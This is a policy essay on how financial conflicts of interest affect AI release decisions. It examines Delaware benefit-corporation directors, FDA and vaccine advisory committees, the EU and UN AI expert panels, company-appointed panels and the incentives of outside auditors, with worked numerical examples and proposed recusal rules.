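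An AI company could make a similar argument. If everyone who can interpret a model's test results owns stock in the company, a stockholder has to interpret them. But that person doesn't also have to vote on the release. She can explain the results to directors who own no stock, and they can decide.

The company can also choose to pay a few specialists in cash, whereas the judges in *Will* could not do their job without having an interest in judges' pay. If the company has never tried this, it created the necessity itself.

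Even in an emergency, some people have a smaller conflict than others. Suppose three people can interpret the results: a founder with $20 billion in stock, a research director with $44 million, and an engineer who joined last month and has $400,000. A 4 percent fall in the share price would cost them $800 million, $1.76 million and $16,000 respectively. The engineer is the best choice on financial grounds, but she may be afraid to contradict the other two. The company could buy her stock at a fixed price before she opens the results, and have her report directly to directors without a stake. It could then use the next six months to hire or train a second person on the same terms, so it wouldn't need the exception again.

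### Stock-owning directors in Delaware

Both Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are public benefit corporations under Delaware law, so their directors must balance stockholders' returns, the interests of people the company affects, and the company's public purpose. According to the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, owning the company's stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest in that balancing, unless it would at an ordinary corporation.

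At an ordinary corporation, owning stock usually wouldn't require a director to step aside. Directors there work for the stockholders, so owning stock gives them the same interest. The Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* takes this approach in its rules on deals with insiders, which exclude benefits that stockholders share generally from a director's "material interest." If a delay lowers the share price, a founder loses far more money than a small investor, but both lose the same proportion of their holdings. A director would be in a different position if he also owned a data center that would lose a contract because of the delay.

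This reasoning is much weaker when the stockholders' interests conflict with public safety. A director who owns stock shares the stockholders' interests but has no matching stake in the safety of people the model might harm. Delaware's rule is justified on practical grounds, because without it founders would have a conflict in most of the important decisions at companies they run. But under that rule, the law does not require recusal in the cases where a financial stake is most likely to distort a judgment about AI risk.

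The rule also affects directors' liability. Delaware treats a director as having met her duties to the company and its stockholders if her balancing decision was informed and disinterested, and if some person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. A founder with $20 billion of stock can count as disinterested when he votes to release a model. Dario Amodei's ordinary shares would probably not have disqualified him under this provision from breaking a tie on Anthropic's six-member board in October 2026, though the company's charter could set a stricter standard.

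Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balance, so other people harmed by a release cannot. In a listed company, the stockholders suing must own at least 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, $2 million is about 24,100 shares. The safety officer's $6 million in stock is enough for her to sue, but the decision she would be challenging may have made her richer.

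The Delaware Court of Chancery issued the first substantial ruling on these provisions in July 2026, in *Drakes Landing Associates L.P. vs Tilden Park Capital Management L.P* (2026). MPower, a public benefit corporation that lends to international students, urgently needed cash. According to *Delaware Court of Chancery Holds That Statutory Safe Harbor Protects PBC Directors* (Glover and Korn, 2026), two of its lenders offered $20 million on terms that could raise their share of the company from about 25 to 85 percent. Two MPower directors who had been chosen by one of the lenders recused themselves. Three other directors then formed a committee, hired their own lawyers and financial adviser, and looked for a better offer before accepting the lenders' offer.

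Stockholders sued the committee and lost. They conceded that its members were disinterested, and complained only that it should have searched harder for a better deal. The court said this concerned just one of the three interests directors must balance, and that the stockholders had not alleged the committee failed to inform itself about the other two. This should reassure a committee that wants to delay a dangerous model, because stockholders would struggle to win a lawsuit merely by pointing to lost revenue.

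Directors have further protection from liability if there is no conflict of interest, but the court did not decide whether the whole board must be free of conflicts or only those who made the decision. A company that wants the broadest protection therefore can't assume that a committee without conflicts is enough if other directors have them. The case was about financing, so it is only indirect evidence of how a court would treat a safety decision.

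### A rule for a board of seven

Suppose an AI company in Delaware has seven directors. Four of them own stock, including the chief executive, and three own none. The company could adopt this rule:

1. **Decisions covered.** The rule applies to any decision to release a new model, start or resume a large training run, or weaken a safeguard. Any of the three directors without stock can add another decision.
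2. **Stakes covered.** Directors step aside if they or their spouses own any stock in the company, a competitor, a major supplier or a major investor. Broad index funds don't count.
3. **Disputes.** The directors without a stake decide by majority whether the rule applies.
4. **Briefing.** Directors who step aside may provide facts in writing and answer questions at a recorded meeting. They leave before the discussion and don't lobby the others in private.
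5. **Voting.** The three directors without stock form a committee with the board's full power over these decisions. Two of them must vote in favor before the company can go ahead.

The third clause fills a gap in OpenAI's 2019 voting rule, which did not say who would decide whether a conflict existed.

The committee is necessary because of how Delaware counts votes. By default, a board needs a majority of its directors present, which here means four, so the three without stock can't meet alone. If all seven attend and the four with stock abstain, the three still can't approve anything, because a decision needs a majority of those present, or four votes. The bylaws could lower the quorum to a third of the board, which would let the three meet alone, but a single absence would then stop the meeting. A committee of three needs only two members present by default.

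If each member independently misses one urgent meeting in ten, all three will be available 73 percent of the time, and at least two will be available 97 percent of the time. When only two attend, both have to agree. The law lets members appoint a substitute in some circumstances, but the substitute must be another director, and all the other directors own stock. Adding a fourth director without stock would solve this.

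### Testing the rule

Suppose the four stockholders and one of the other three members support a release, while the remaining two want three more months of testing. The full board would approve the release by five to two. Under the rule, the committee delays it by two to one, even though nobody's beliefs have changed.

The rule fails if the chief executive calls the same model a minor update and never mentions it to the committee. The company could prevent this by making the committee's approval a technical requirement for every release, and by having engineers send the committee a weekly list of planned releases. The committee could approve trivial releases with little review.

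Briefings are a harder problem, because someone who has stepped aside and has no vote can still decide the outcome by briefing those who do. Suppose the committee will delay the model if it thinks the chance of serious harm is above 10 percent. A research chief who owns stock and has stepped aside tells the committee that the chance is 5 percent. An engineer without stock puts it at 20 percent. If the committee gives the research chief's estimate 70 percent of the weight because he is more senior, it arrives at 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 20 = 9.5 percent and approves the release. If it weighs the two estimates equally, it arrives at 12.5 percent and delays the release.

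Banning the engineer from the room would remove his influence, but the committee might then misunderstand the model. It would do better to read his test results and write down a preliminary view before questioning him. He could explain what a test measured without giving his own estimate of the danger. The committee shouldn't count on the law to require this care, because Delaware protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's employees.

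The four directors with stock might also try to get rid of the rule. If an ordinary board resolution created the committee, they could abolish it by four votes to three just before a release. The company should therefore put the rule in its charter, which the board can't change without stockholders' approval. Where founders control the stockholders' vote, the charter should also require the committee's consent to any change. The three committee members also need some protection for their seats, since a director who expects the other four to replace her may hesitate to vote against them.

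One objection is that directors who lose nothing from a delay may be too cautious. They might hold back a useful model for months because nobody will blame them for benefits people never received. The company could limit this by requiring the committee to give written reasons, name the test results that would change its mind, and vote again by a fixed date. Directors with stock could submit new evidence before that vote, but they couldn't take part in it.

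Finally, one of the four might sell all her stock after reading worrying test results and ask to vote on the model. Because she may still be biased after the sale, the rule should let her vote on the next model instead. If she has valuable expertise, she can answer the committee's questions about this one.

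## Choosing members of an independent advisory panel

When most of the people who understand a decision have a stake in it, an institution can ask outsiders for advice. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new drugs, has more than 30 advisory committees for this purpose. Their members discuss the evidence in public and often vote on questions such as whether to approve a drug. The FDA doesn't have to follow the vote, but the American Action Forum cites a study in which the agency's decisions matched the committees' advice in 88 percent of drug approval cases over ten years.

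Outside experts can have conflicts too. Doctors who know a drug well may have learned about it while working for its maker, and many people who can judge an AI model have worked for an AI company.

### How the FDA screens its advisers

GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026) describes the screening, which has four steps:

1. Before each meeting, a member fills in a confidential form. It covers investments, contracts and grants linked to the topic, including those of her spouse and dependent children, and any relationship that might make her look partial.
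2. FDA staff check the form for conflicts. They rely on what the member declares and don't consult other records.
3. If they find a financial conflict, they exclude her from the meeting or seek a waiver under section 208, the federal conflict-of-interest law.
4. At least 15 days before the meeting, the FDA publishes any waiver, with the size of the interest and the reason for allowing it.

The FDA can also let a member take part when she has no financial conflict but has, say, a close relationship with someone at the company. It granted 123 of these permissions between fiscal years 2018 and 2024 and doesn't publish them, so the public can learn that an adviser owns stock in a company but not that she is friends with its founder.

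One waiver concerned a January 2025 meeting about an injection for leg pain. A member owned between $25,000 and $50,000 of stock in two competing companies. The FDA said it needed the member's expertise and noted that the stock made up less than 5 percent of the member's investments outside real estate. A 4 percent fall in both share prices would have cost the member at most $2,000.

The FDA excludes few people from its advisory panels over conflicts of interest. For 17 meetings about opioids and other painkillers between 2018 and 2025, it sent 496 invitations, excluded members 15 times and granted one waiver. Its cancer drug committee had more conflicts, with 57 exclusions and 24 waivers from 673 invitations.

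Congress has tightened the rules and then loosened them. A 2007 law capped the share of meeting places that the FDA could fill using waivers and lowered the cap every year until 2012, after which Congress removed it. Waivers still remained rare, going to no more than about 4 percent of participants a year from 2015 to 2024.

How the FDA makes these decisions has become harder to check. Until 2019, it had a public ten-step procedure for deciding whether a member had a conflict and whether the member's expertise outweighed the conflict. The agency withdrew the document to update it and had not published a replacement by March 2026. Without one, outsiders can't tell whether the agency treats members with similar holdings alike.

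In April 2025 the FDA's commissioner announced that the agency would remove industry representatives from its advisory committees wherever the law allowed. These representatives have no vote, and the conflict rules don't apply to them because everyone knows whose interests they represent. Removing them may change the discussion, but it doesn't address undeclared financial ties among voting members. In 2025 the FDA also held five meetings of what it calls expert panels. Its officials say the federal law on advisory committees doesn't cover these panels. An agency can avoid its own safeguards by taking advice from a group with a different name.

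### Whether members with ties vote differently

*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie et al., 2006) reviews the transcripts of 221 FDA drug committee meetings from 2001 to 2004. At 73 percent of them, at least one committee member or voting consultant declared a conflict.

The researchers could analyze a yes-or-no vote on a particular drug at 76 meetings. At 23 of these, the panel was split and included members with ties to an affected company. Members with ties were 10 percent more likely to support the drug than members without them at the same meeting. For example, if 60 percent of the members without ties supported a drug, about 66 percent of those with ties would.

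Voters with ties to a competitor were 20 percent more likely to support the drug, which is puzzling because its approval would presumably hurt that competitor. Ties to the drug's own maker showed no clear effect, but the researchers had data from only 11 meetings. They suggest that a tie to any company might signal a favorable attitude to industry. If so, making members sell their shares wouldn't change the panel's votes, but choosing different members would.

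Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees*, had much more data, covering 15,739 votes by 1,379 members between 1997 and 2011. She separated members with ties only to the drug's maker from those who also had ties to its competitors, and compared their odds of voting for the maker with those of members without ties. Odds are the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no. The last column below assumes that members without ties vote yes 60 percent of the time, which gives them odds of 1.5:

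| Member's ties | Odds compared with no ties | Chance of voting yes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 60% |
| Drug's maker and competitors | 1.16 (could easily be chance) | 64% |
| Drug's maker only | 1.49 | 69% |
| Advisory board of the drug's maker only | 4.97 | 88% |

Ties to several companies may bias a panelist in opposite directions. A panel judging one AI model might therefore do better with a consultant who has worked for four AI companies than with one who has worked only for the model's developer. That advantage would disappear if the panel were judging an industry-wide pause, because all four companies might oppose it.

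Neither study can separate the effect of money from the opinions members already held. When a company picks doctors for its advisory board, it is likely to invite those who think well of its drug, and they might have voted for the drug without the invitation.

In *Conflicts of Interest on Expert Committees*, Cooper and Golec found little significant evidence that FDA advisers vote in their financial interest, and stronger evidence that a member's expertise and links to advocacy groups affect votes. *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, a review of research published up to November 2024, also calls the evidence on members' votes mixed. The average effect is probably small, but Pham-Kanter's results are a good reason to keep people who advise only one company off panels that judge its products.

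### How ten votes kept two painkillers alive

In February 2005 an FDA panel considered whether the painkillers Bextra and Celebrex should stay on the market and whether Vioxx should return to it. The panel agreed that all three posed risks to the heart. According to CBS News, ten of the 32 panel members had done some work for Merck, Pfizer or Novartis, which made these drugs or a similar one.

The table shows the votes for and against allowing each drug. The Celebrex figures are calculated from totals in California Healthline's *10 Members of FDA Advisory Committee on COX-2 Inhibitors Had Past Ties*.

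| Drug | Ten members with ties | Other members | Whole panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bextra | 9–1 | 8–12 | 17–13 |
| Vioxx | 9–1 | 8–14 | 17–15 |
| Celebrex | 10–0 | 21–1 | 31–1 |

Without the votes of the ten members with financial ties, the panel would have rejected Bextra and Vioxx. But when Lurie and colleagues excluded members with ties from the vote counts at the meetings they studied, no meeting's outcome changed.

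Both findings can be true because leaving out some voters reverses a result only when a majority of the others disagree with it. A typical meeting in the study had about 13 voters. Suppose they support a drug by 10 votes to 3, and four of the supporters have financial ties. Without those four, the drug still wins by 6 to 3, so the recount would show the same outcome even if the company had bought all four votes. In 34 of the 76 meetings the vote was unanimous, so no recount could have reversed it.

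The size of the bias also matters. If a tie raises a member's chance of voting yes from 60 to 66 percent, four members with ties add an average of 4 × 0.06 = 0.24 yes votes, which would rarely change the outcome. But 90 percent of the members with ties supported Bextra, compared with 40 percent of the others. The ten members with ties therefore cast five more votes for it than they would have at their colleagues' rate. If those five votes had gone the other way, the 17–13 vote for Bextra would have been 12–18.

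These figures don't prove that money caused the difference. The ten may have known the drugs better, or the companies may have hired them because they already liked the drugs.

Recounting votes without the conflicted members can also exaggerate the influence of financial ties. Lurie and colleagues found that excluding these members would have made the vote less favorable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favorable at only 8. But if three supporters leave a committee that voted 10–3 for a drug, its lead shrinks from seven votes to four, whatever their reasons for supporting it. Since committees usually favored the drugs, this arithmetic could account for much of the imbalance.

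A recount also can't show whether a respected member with financial ties persuaded colleagues who have none. To look for this influence, Lurie and colleagues tested whether committees with more conflicted members were more favorable to the drug, and found no relationship.

An AI company's panel would probably agree about most routine updates, so a yearly count of reversed decisions might make its financial conflicts look harmless. Anyone assessing the panel should look at close votes separately, because a few members with financial ties are most likely to change the outcome there.

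The study didn't include the painkiller meeting, which took place after the study period. The FDA had also classified it as a general meeting rather than one about specific products. California Healthline's *Grassley Requests Information on FDA’s COX-2 Inhibitor Panel’s Financial Ties to Industry* reports a similar explanation for how the FDA had handled the members' ties: the meeting raised "issues of broad applicability". An AI panel's conflict rule should also cover general questions, since advice on how to test models can affect one company's next release.

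### Ties that the form can miss

A panel member can have no financial tie when she votes and still hope for one later. In *Hidden Conflicts?*, an investigation for *Science*, Piller (2018) examined payments to 107 physicians who had advised the FDA on 28 drugs. Most later received money for travel, consulting or research from the makers of those drugs or their competitors. Forty received more than $10,000, including seven who received more than $1 million.

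The FDA's form asks about contracts under negotiation, but it can't capture an offer that a company hasn't made yet.

The investigation doesn't prove that the companies were rewarding votes. The FDA had approved all 28 drugs, and a company may want to hire a leading specialist regardless of how she voted. A better test would compare later payments to advisers who supported a drug with payments to those who opposed it.

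An advisory panel on AI could set a cooling-off period for such payments, but it would need a way to check compliance. The Hospitalist's *Conflicts of interest among FDA advisers* explains that *Science* could investigate the doctors because a federal website, Open Payments, lists what drug companies pay them. AI companies could publish a similar list of their payments to outside researchers.

People who don't vote on a committee can still influence it. Members of the public can speak at FDA meetings, and the agency encourages but doesn't require them to disclose their financial interests. The review of research found that speakers with financial conflicts had 3 to 6.1 times the odds of giving favorable testimony. Lurie and colleagues counted 47 cases in which a drug's maker had flown a speaker to the meeting.

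*Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) examines the patient and consumer representatives on FDA committees, some of whom are active in organizations that drug companies help to fund. At some committee meetings, more than half of these representatives had such ties, according to RAPS's *Study*. An AI panel could have the same problem if it reserved a seat for a safety nonprofit that depended on donations from one AI company's employees.

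### Whether independent members know less

Strict conflict-of-interest rules can exclude the person a committee most needs. Lurie and colleagues describe a meeting on the heart risks of the diabetes drug muraglitazar that no cardiologist attended, partly because the committee's only cardiologist had a conflict. Cooper and Golec report that the average expertise of committee members fell sharply after a law effectively excluded people with financial conflicts.

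This is the best argument for waivers, but a fall in average expertise doesn't show that the committees gave worse advice. Whether they did depends on how much the lost knowledge would have helped and how much the conflicts would have hurt.

Suppose a panel of seven decides by majority vote whether an AI model is dangerous, with each member judging separately. If the model is dangerous, an expert with no ties to the developer would recognize the danger 70 percent of the time. The developer's former consultants know its models better, and an unbiased one would recognize the danger 80 percent of the time. A panel of experts without ties would then catch it 87 percent of the time, and a panel of unbiased consultants 97 percent. But if bias lowers each consultant's rate to 65 percent, their panel would catch it only 80 percent of the time.

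In this example, the consultants are the better choice as long as bias lowers their accuracy by less than the ten percentage points that their greater knowledge adds. The threshold would probably be lower in practice. Consultants to the same company may all miss the same danger, so having seven of them would help less than calculated.

It is also unclear how scarce independent experts are. Seven of the 16 committees that Lurie and colleagues studied kept their conflict rates to 20 percent or less, which they take as evidence that a determined agency can find people without ties. But the rates ranged from 10 percent for reproductive health to 51 percent for anesthetics, so independent experts may be much harder to find in some fields than in others. Citeline's *US FDA Advisory Committee Reboot (Part II)* reports that the FDA still struggles to seat the right experts. It raises the question,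 for instance, of whether a committee on a rare disease should exclude one of the few specialists in the world because she helped run a trial.

Active recruitment can widen the pool of candidates for a panel. In September 2026, the FDA began a national search for scientists and consumer representatives to fill current and expected vacancies on its committees (FDA, 2026). AI panels could include people who have not worked for the leading companies, such as software security testers and industrial accident investigators. They would need time and technical help to learn how the models work.

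A committee can also learn from an expert without giving her a vote. The FDA invites guest speakers, who must disclose their interests but don't need a formal waiver. At 17 meetings on opioids and other painkillers, 15 of the 22 guests made statements about their financial interests, such as consulting fees from drug companies. An AI panel could read the original test results and then question the developer's researchers in the same way.

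### When a conflict rule removes a whole panel

In June 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, which recommends who should receive each vaccine and when. According to The Sun Malaysia, Kennedy had said the committee was rife with conflicts of interest.

He had also claimed that 97 percent of its members had conflicts. Think Global Health traces that figure to a 2009 audit of forms from all the advisory bodies at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the agency this committee advises. The audit was about omissions on the forms, and someone who leaves a line blank may have no conflict.

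Kanter and colleagues (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Federal Vaccine Advisory Committees*, measured how common reported conflicts were at the committee's meetings. The rate fell from 42.8 percent in 2000 to 5 percent in 2024, according to BioSpace's *Conflicts of Interest in Vaccine Committees Have Been Plunging for Decades*. Over the same period, the rate on the FDA's vaccine committee fell from 11.1 percent to less than 4 percent.

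Kennedy was right that the committee had once had many conflicts. By 2024, though, an ordinary conflict rule would have excluded about one member from a typical meeting, since five percent of 17 members is less than one person. The true rate may have been higher, because the researchers could count only the conflicts that members reported. But CIDRAP's *Despite RFK Jr claims, conflicts of interest among federal vaccine advisers* notes that the researchers also counted some interests that the CDC might not have treated as conflicts.

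Kennedy instead appointed eight new members, many of them anti-vaccine advocates, according to HealthDay (2025). Whatever his motive, the complaint about conflicts allowed him to change the committee's views on vaccines as well as its financial interests.

In July 2026 another committee under Kennedy's department considered whether specialized pharmacies should be allowed to make seven peptides that wellness influencers had promoted. The FDA had restricted some of them over safety concerns, and Kennedy wanted wider access. ArentFox Schiff's *The (Pep)Tides Turn* reports that eight of the committee's 14 members were recent appointees under Kennedy. PBS reported that at least seven members had financial ties to the peptide industry, including some who owned clinics that sold peptides.

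The committee supported six of the seven peptides, often against the advice of the FDA's own scientists. It backed BPC-157 by 8 votes to 6 with one abstention, according to RAPS's *FDA advisory committee backs two controversial peptides* (2026). If seven members with ties all voted for it, the others opposed it by 6 to 1, but if those seven split 4 to 3 in favor, so did the others. We can't tell from the total whether the ties mattered, so a panel should publish each member's vote beside their declared interests.

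The two cases show that officials can apply concerns about conflicts unevenly. OrthoAtlanta's *FDA Scientists Warn Against Expanded Peptide Access As Kennedy Reshapes Advisory Panel* (2026) reports that Peter Lurie, now president of the Center for Science in the Public Interest, said a "reputable" panel would usually exclude people with a financial interest in the result.

The same thing could easily happen to a panel on AI. Many AI researchers used to work for an AI company or have taken a grant, a consulting fee or free computing credit from one. If every tie counts as a conflict, an official or executive who dislikes a panel's advice can find a reason to dismiss almost any member and then overlook the same ties in the replacements.

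A narrower rule would be harder to misuse. It would list the disqualifying interests in advance, and someone other than the person who appoints the panel would apply it. That person would give written reasons for each member and could remove only those with a listed interest. Replacements would have to pass the same test before joining. Fixed terms that end in different years would also prevent one official from replacing everyone at once.

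### The European Union's scientific panel

The EU's AI Act created a panel of independent experts to advise the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the act for general-purpose models. The Commission announced in June 2026 that it had recruited 60 experts. The Commission says they can alert the AI Office to large-scale risks and advise it on how to classify and evaluate models.

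The European Commission's *Scientific panel of independent experts* (2025) bars members from working for an AI provider, or having a contract with one, if this could affect their independence. Without that condition, the rule would exclude anyone who pays for a chatbot, because they have a contract with its provider. But the condition leaves unclear whether a professor can serve if their university laboratory receives free computing credit.

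This rule mentions jobs and contracts but not shares. A member who owns €500,000 of stock in an AI company must declare the holding if it could reasonably appear to compromise her independence. The AI Office must then decide what to do, since the EU AI Act makes it responsible for managing conflicts. A ban on stock in AI companies would be simpler, and officials would not have to decide how large a holding is acceptable.

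Unlike the FDA's forms, the declarations are public. According to the European Commission's (2025) call for experts, they cover close relatives, and members must update them when their circumstances change. The panel also publishes its opinions and recommendations, so a journalist could compare a member's declaration with her advice.

The ban on jobs and contracts lasts only for a member's term, so a member could sign a consulting contract with an AI company the day after leaving. Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office* gives the term as two years, renewable. A member who wants to be reappointed has a reason to please the Commission, although the law forbids members to take instructions from anyone. The Commission could reduce that pressure by appointing members for a single, longer term. The fees members receive are also relevant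 to assessing their independence.

Because the panel only advises, the AI Office could receive a warning about a model and decide to do nothing. Publishing the warning would make inaction more embarrassing. Requiring the Office to reply in writing by a fixed date would also give outsiders its reasons.

### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) set up a separate global scientific panel on AI. The UN secretary-general proposed 40 members from more than 2,600 applicants, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. They serve three years in a personal capacity and publish an annual report on AI's opportunities and risks.

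Minkara writes in a UN summary that some members come from the private sector. They may understand the latest models better than anyone else on the panel. But an employee who must advise on AI risk in a personal capacity still gets a salary, and perhaps stock, from her company.

Negotiators tightened the conflict-of-interest rule while drafting the resolution. One draft by the United Nations (2025) only encouraged candidates to disclose their conflicts. A later United Nations draft required candidates to disclose them and to keep doing so if appointed. Under a disclosure rule, a member could still keep $1 million of AI stock after reporting it.

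Tech Policy Press reports that the panel gets its money from three high-income governments and a private fund whose wealth comes from the technology sector, and argues that the panel's first report does not establish its independence. It is unclear how much this matters, since donors can't necessarily influence particular findings. The UN could reduce the concern by pooling contributions several years in advance and keeping donors out of decisions about staff and topics.

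Tech Policy Press also compares how other scientific bodies handle members' declarations of interest. The European Medicines Agency publishes them in a searchable database, while the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change keeps them confidential and has a standing committee review them. Publication lets outsiders look for conflicts that officials missed, but confidentiality might encourage members to answer more fully about family money or job negotiations. The UN panel could combine the two by publishing companies and rough amounts and letting a small committee see the rest.

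Governments can create conflicts of interest too. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that Ukraine raised concerns about a possible conflict involving an expert Russia had nominated. Selling shares wouldn't remove a conflict that arises because a panel member's government expects loyalty.

Governments are free to ignore the panel's report, so its influence will depend heavily on whether they trust the panel's members. Even the appearance of a conflict of interest could therefore reduce that influence.

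### Panels appointed by the company under review

AI companies sometimes appoint their own advisers. DeepMind's health division had a panel of independent reviewers, for example, and OpenAI convened a commission to advise on its nonprofit. A company can create such a panel without a new law and can give it access to confidential information. But unless the company gives up some control, it can also choose sympathetic members, set their fees and close the panel.

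Suppose an AI company pays each member of a safety panel $100,000 a year and bans them from owning its stock. One member thinks she has a 10 percent chance of losing her place next year if she supports a release, and 50 percent if she opposes it. Opposing the release would cost her $40,000 on average (0.4 × $100,000).

Panel members would have much less to lose by criticizing the company if it gave each of them a single three-year term and put all their fees into an account that it can't touch. It could also ask a university or a national academy of sciences to choose the members, so that nobody is chosen for agreeing with the company. The body that chooses them shouldn't depend on the company for grants.

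The panel would need the right to publish its advice without the company's permission, after removing details that would help attackers. Otherwise, the company could publish the reassuring reports and withhold the worrying ones. The panel would then always seem to agree with the company, even if its members had privately objected to half of the releases.

Finally, the company's board should have to respond to the panel's advice before it acts. If the panel recommends three more months of testing, the directors could still release the model without waiting, but they would first have to publish their reasons and record how each of them voted. If the danger is too serious to leave to a board whose members own stock, the company could let the panel block the release until directors with no financial stake have reviewed it.

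## Hiring outside auditors

A company that wants its models checked more closely than a part-time panel can manage may hire an auditor, an outside firm whose staff read internal records, interview employees and repeat tests. But the company usually chooses and pays the auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) wrote in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that they knew of no audit market that worked any other way.

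### What a bad report could cost the auditor

Suppose an AI company pays its auditor $5 million a year, and the auditor expects to keep the work for another five years, for a total of $25 million. The auditor finds that the company's safeguards are inadequate and thinks that reporting this would raise the chance of dismissal by 30 percentage points. Reporting it would then reduce the auditor's expected revenue by 0.30 × $25 million = $7.5 million, about 31 times what the safety officer with $6 million in stock stands to lose from a delay.

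The $7.5 million is revenue, so the loss in profit would be smaller, especially if the auditor could quickly move its staff to another client. The 30 percent is invented, but Moore and colleagues cite research showing that companies are more likely to change auditors after a critical report. They also describe "low-balling", in which an auditor offers a cheap first audit in the hope of higher fees or other work later. An auditor who does this has even more reason to keep the client.

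Softening the report also carries risks. If the model later causes harm and investigators discover what the auditor knew, the auditor's other clients may leave and victims may sue. Suppose the auditor puts the chance of discovery at 5 percent. Softening the report would then be the more expensive choice only if the resulting losses exceeded $150 million. A large accounting firm might have that much to lose. A small AI testing firm would go bankrupt long before losing that much, so the threat would deter it less.

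### How financial auditing limits the conflict

US law has required listed companies to have outside audits since the 1930s. Congress added most of the current rules on auditors' independence in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after the scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Each rule would change the $7.5 million differently.

The SEC's ban on owning shares in a client would not change it at all, because the money comes from fees.

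Limits on consulting would matter more. Moore and colleagues report that by 1999, the major accounting firms earned 66 percent of their revenue and 70 percent of their profits from work other than auditing. If the AI company bought other services from its auditor in the same proportion, the auditor would earn about $14.7 million a year from it, and an unfavorable report would put about $22 million at risk. Sarbanes-Oxley bars auditors from selling many of these services to companies they audit, but it leaves out tax services and allows the new regulator to grant exemptions case by case.

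The act requires audit firms to rotate lead partners every five years. The new partner has no past decisions to defend, but the firm still has $7.5 million at risk.

Another rule has an audit committee of independent directors choose the auditor, so that executives can't dismiss an auditor who criticizes them. If the committee wanted to hear bad news, the added chance of dismissal might fall from 30 to 10 percent, which would leave $2.5 million at risk. But directors who count as independent may still own company stock, and those at an AI company might not welcome a report that delays a release.

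Finally, the act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which sets standards for auditors, inspects their work and can punish them. Inspection makes it riskier to soften a report. If it raised the auditor's chance of being caught from 5 to 20 percent, a penalty of $37.5 million would offset the $7.5 million.

The company still pays the auditor under all these rules. Duflo and colleagues note that three former SEC chairmen testified in favor of requiring companies to change audit firms regularly, but Congress did not adopt this requirement.

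Moore and colleagues want auditors to sell nothing but audits and to serve a fixed term, perhaps five years, during which the client can't dismiss them. A different firm would then take over, because the conflict would return if the contract came up for renewal. Opponents reply that a new auditor is expensive and knows the client less well. Research on whether changing firms improves audits is mixed.

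### The evidence on fees

Researchers have often tested auditors' independence by studying going-concern opinions, in which an auditor warns that a client may soon fail. Clients dislike these warnings because they can frighten lenders and investors. If fees corrupt auditors, those who earn more from a client should be less likely to issue one.

DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, found no significant link between these warnings and consulting fees, audit fees or the two combined. They suggest that auditors fear lawsuits and a damaged reputation more than they value the extra income. *Does Size Matter?* (2000) even found that among companies in possible financial trouble, an auditor's larger clients were more likely to receive a warning.

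Other studies had different results. Biswas, Griffin and Lont found in *Long term trends in non‐audit fees and audit quality* that higher consulting fees reduced the percentage of clients that received warnings around the time Sarbanes-Oxley passed. Companies also had to correct their published accounts more often in those years. Geiger, Basioudis and DeLange found that auditors in Australia with higher consulting fees gave fewer but more accurate warnings. Perhaps auditors learn enough about a client from consulting to avoid false alarms.

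A study that finds no link may also have used too weak a test. *Non-Audit Service Fees and Audit Quality* raises the possibility that going-concern opinions are too crude a measure to detect damage to audit quality.

A more basic limitation is that these studies compare clients who pay a lot with clients who pay less. If auditors go easy on every client who pays them, whatever the fee, this comparison won't reveal it. Credit ratings provide more direct evidence. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake.

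### How a careful auditor can drift

Proof that a fee changed a particular audit is rare. When the SEC held hearings in 2000, accounting firms pointed out that nobody had found an audit compromised by consulting work. Moore and colleagues answer that the commissioners were looking for the wrong kind of evidence, such as an email in which an auditor admits to corruption. They describe a gradual bias, which they call "moral seduction", that produces no such admission because it goes unnoticed.

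In one four-year example, an auditor starts by letting a client keep an accounting practice that is barely acceptable. In the second year, the client goes slightly further, and objecting would raise awkward questions about the first year. In the third, the auditor approves a clear violation in the hope that the client will fix it. By the fourth, the auditor and the client are hiding the violation together.

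An AI auditor could gradually lower its standards in the same way. It might let a company skip a test on a minor update, then on a larger update because it had accepted the first omission, and then on a new model.

According to research that Moore and colleagues cite, people are more willing to approve someone else's biased proposal than to make one themselves. So an auditor who only checks whether a company's safety report is acceptable may pass a conclusion that she would not have reached alone. Moore and colleagues therefore want auditors to make their own assessments, although their experiment with accounting cases found no significant benefit from this when auditors already knew who had hired them.

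Good intentions inside the audit firm may not be enough either. Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, had an internal group to hold its auditors to high standards, but the firm's leaders overruled the group's recommendations about Enron.

Moral seduction is hard to test in real audits because it leaves little evidence. *Ethical Dilemmas in Auditing* supports the idea with 80 experienced auditors' responses to a hypothetical scenario. They were reluctant to warn investors because they feared pushing the client into bankruptcy. That fear is partly concern for the client, so changing who pays the auditor might not remove it.

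### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo and colleagues tested what happens when the audited company no longer chooses or pays its auditor. They worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with high potential to pollute had been required to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the air and wastewater, and reported to the factory and the regulator.

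The old system in Gujarat already had safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could ban those that cheated. Each team could audit at most 15 factories a year, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. Congress had declined to require this kind of rotation of firms in the United States.

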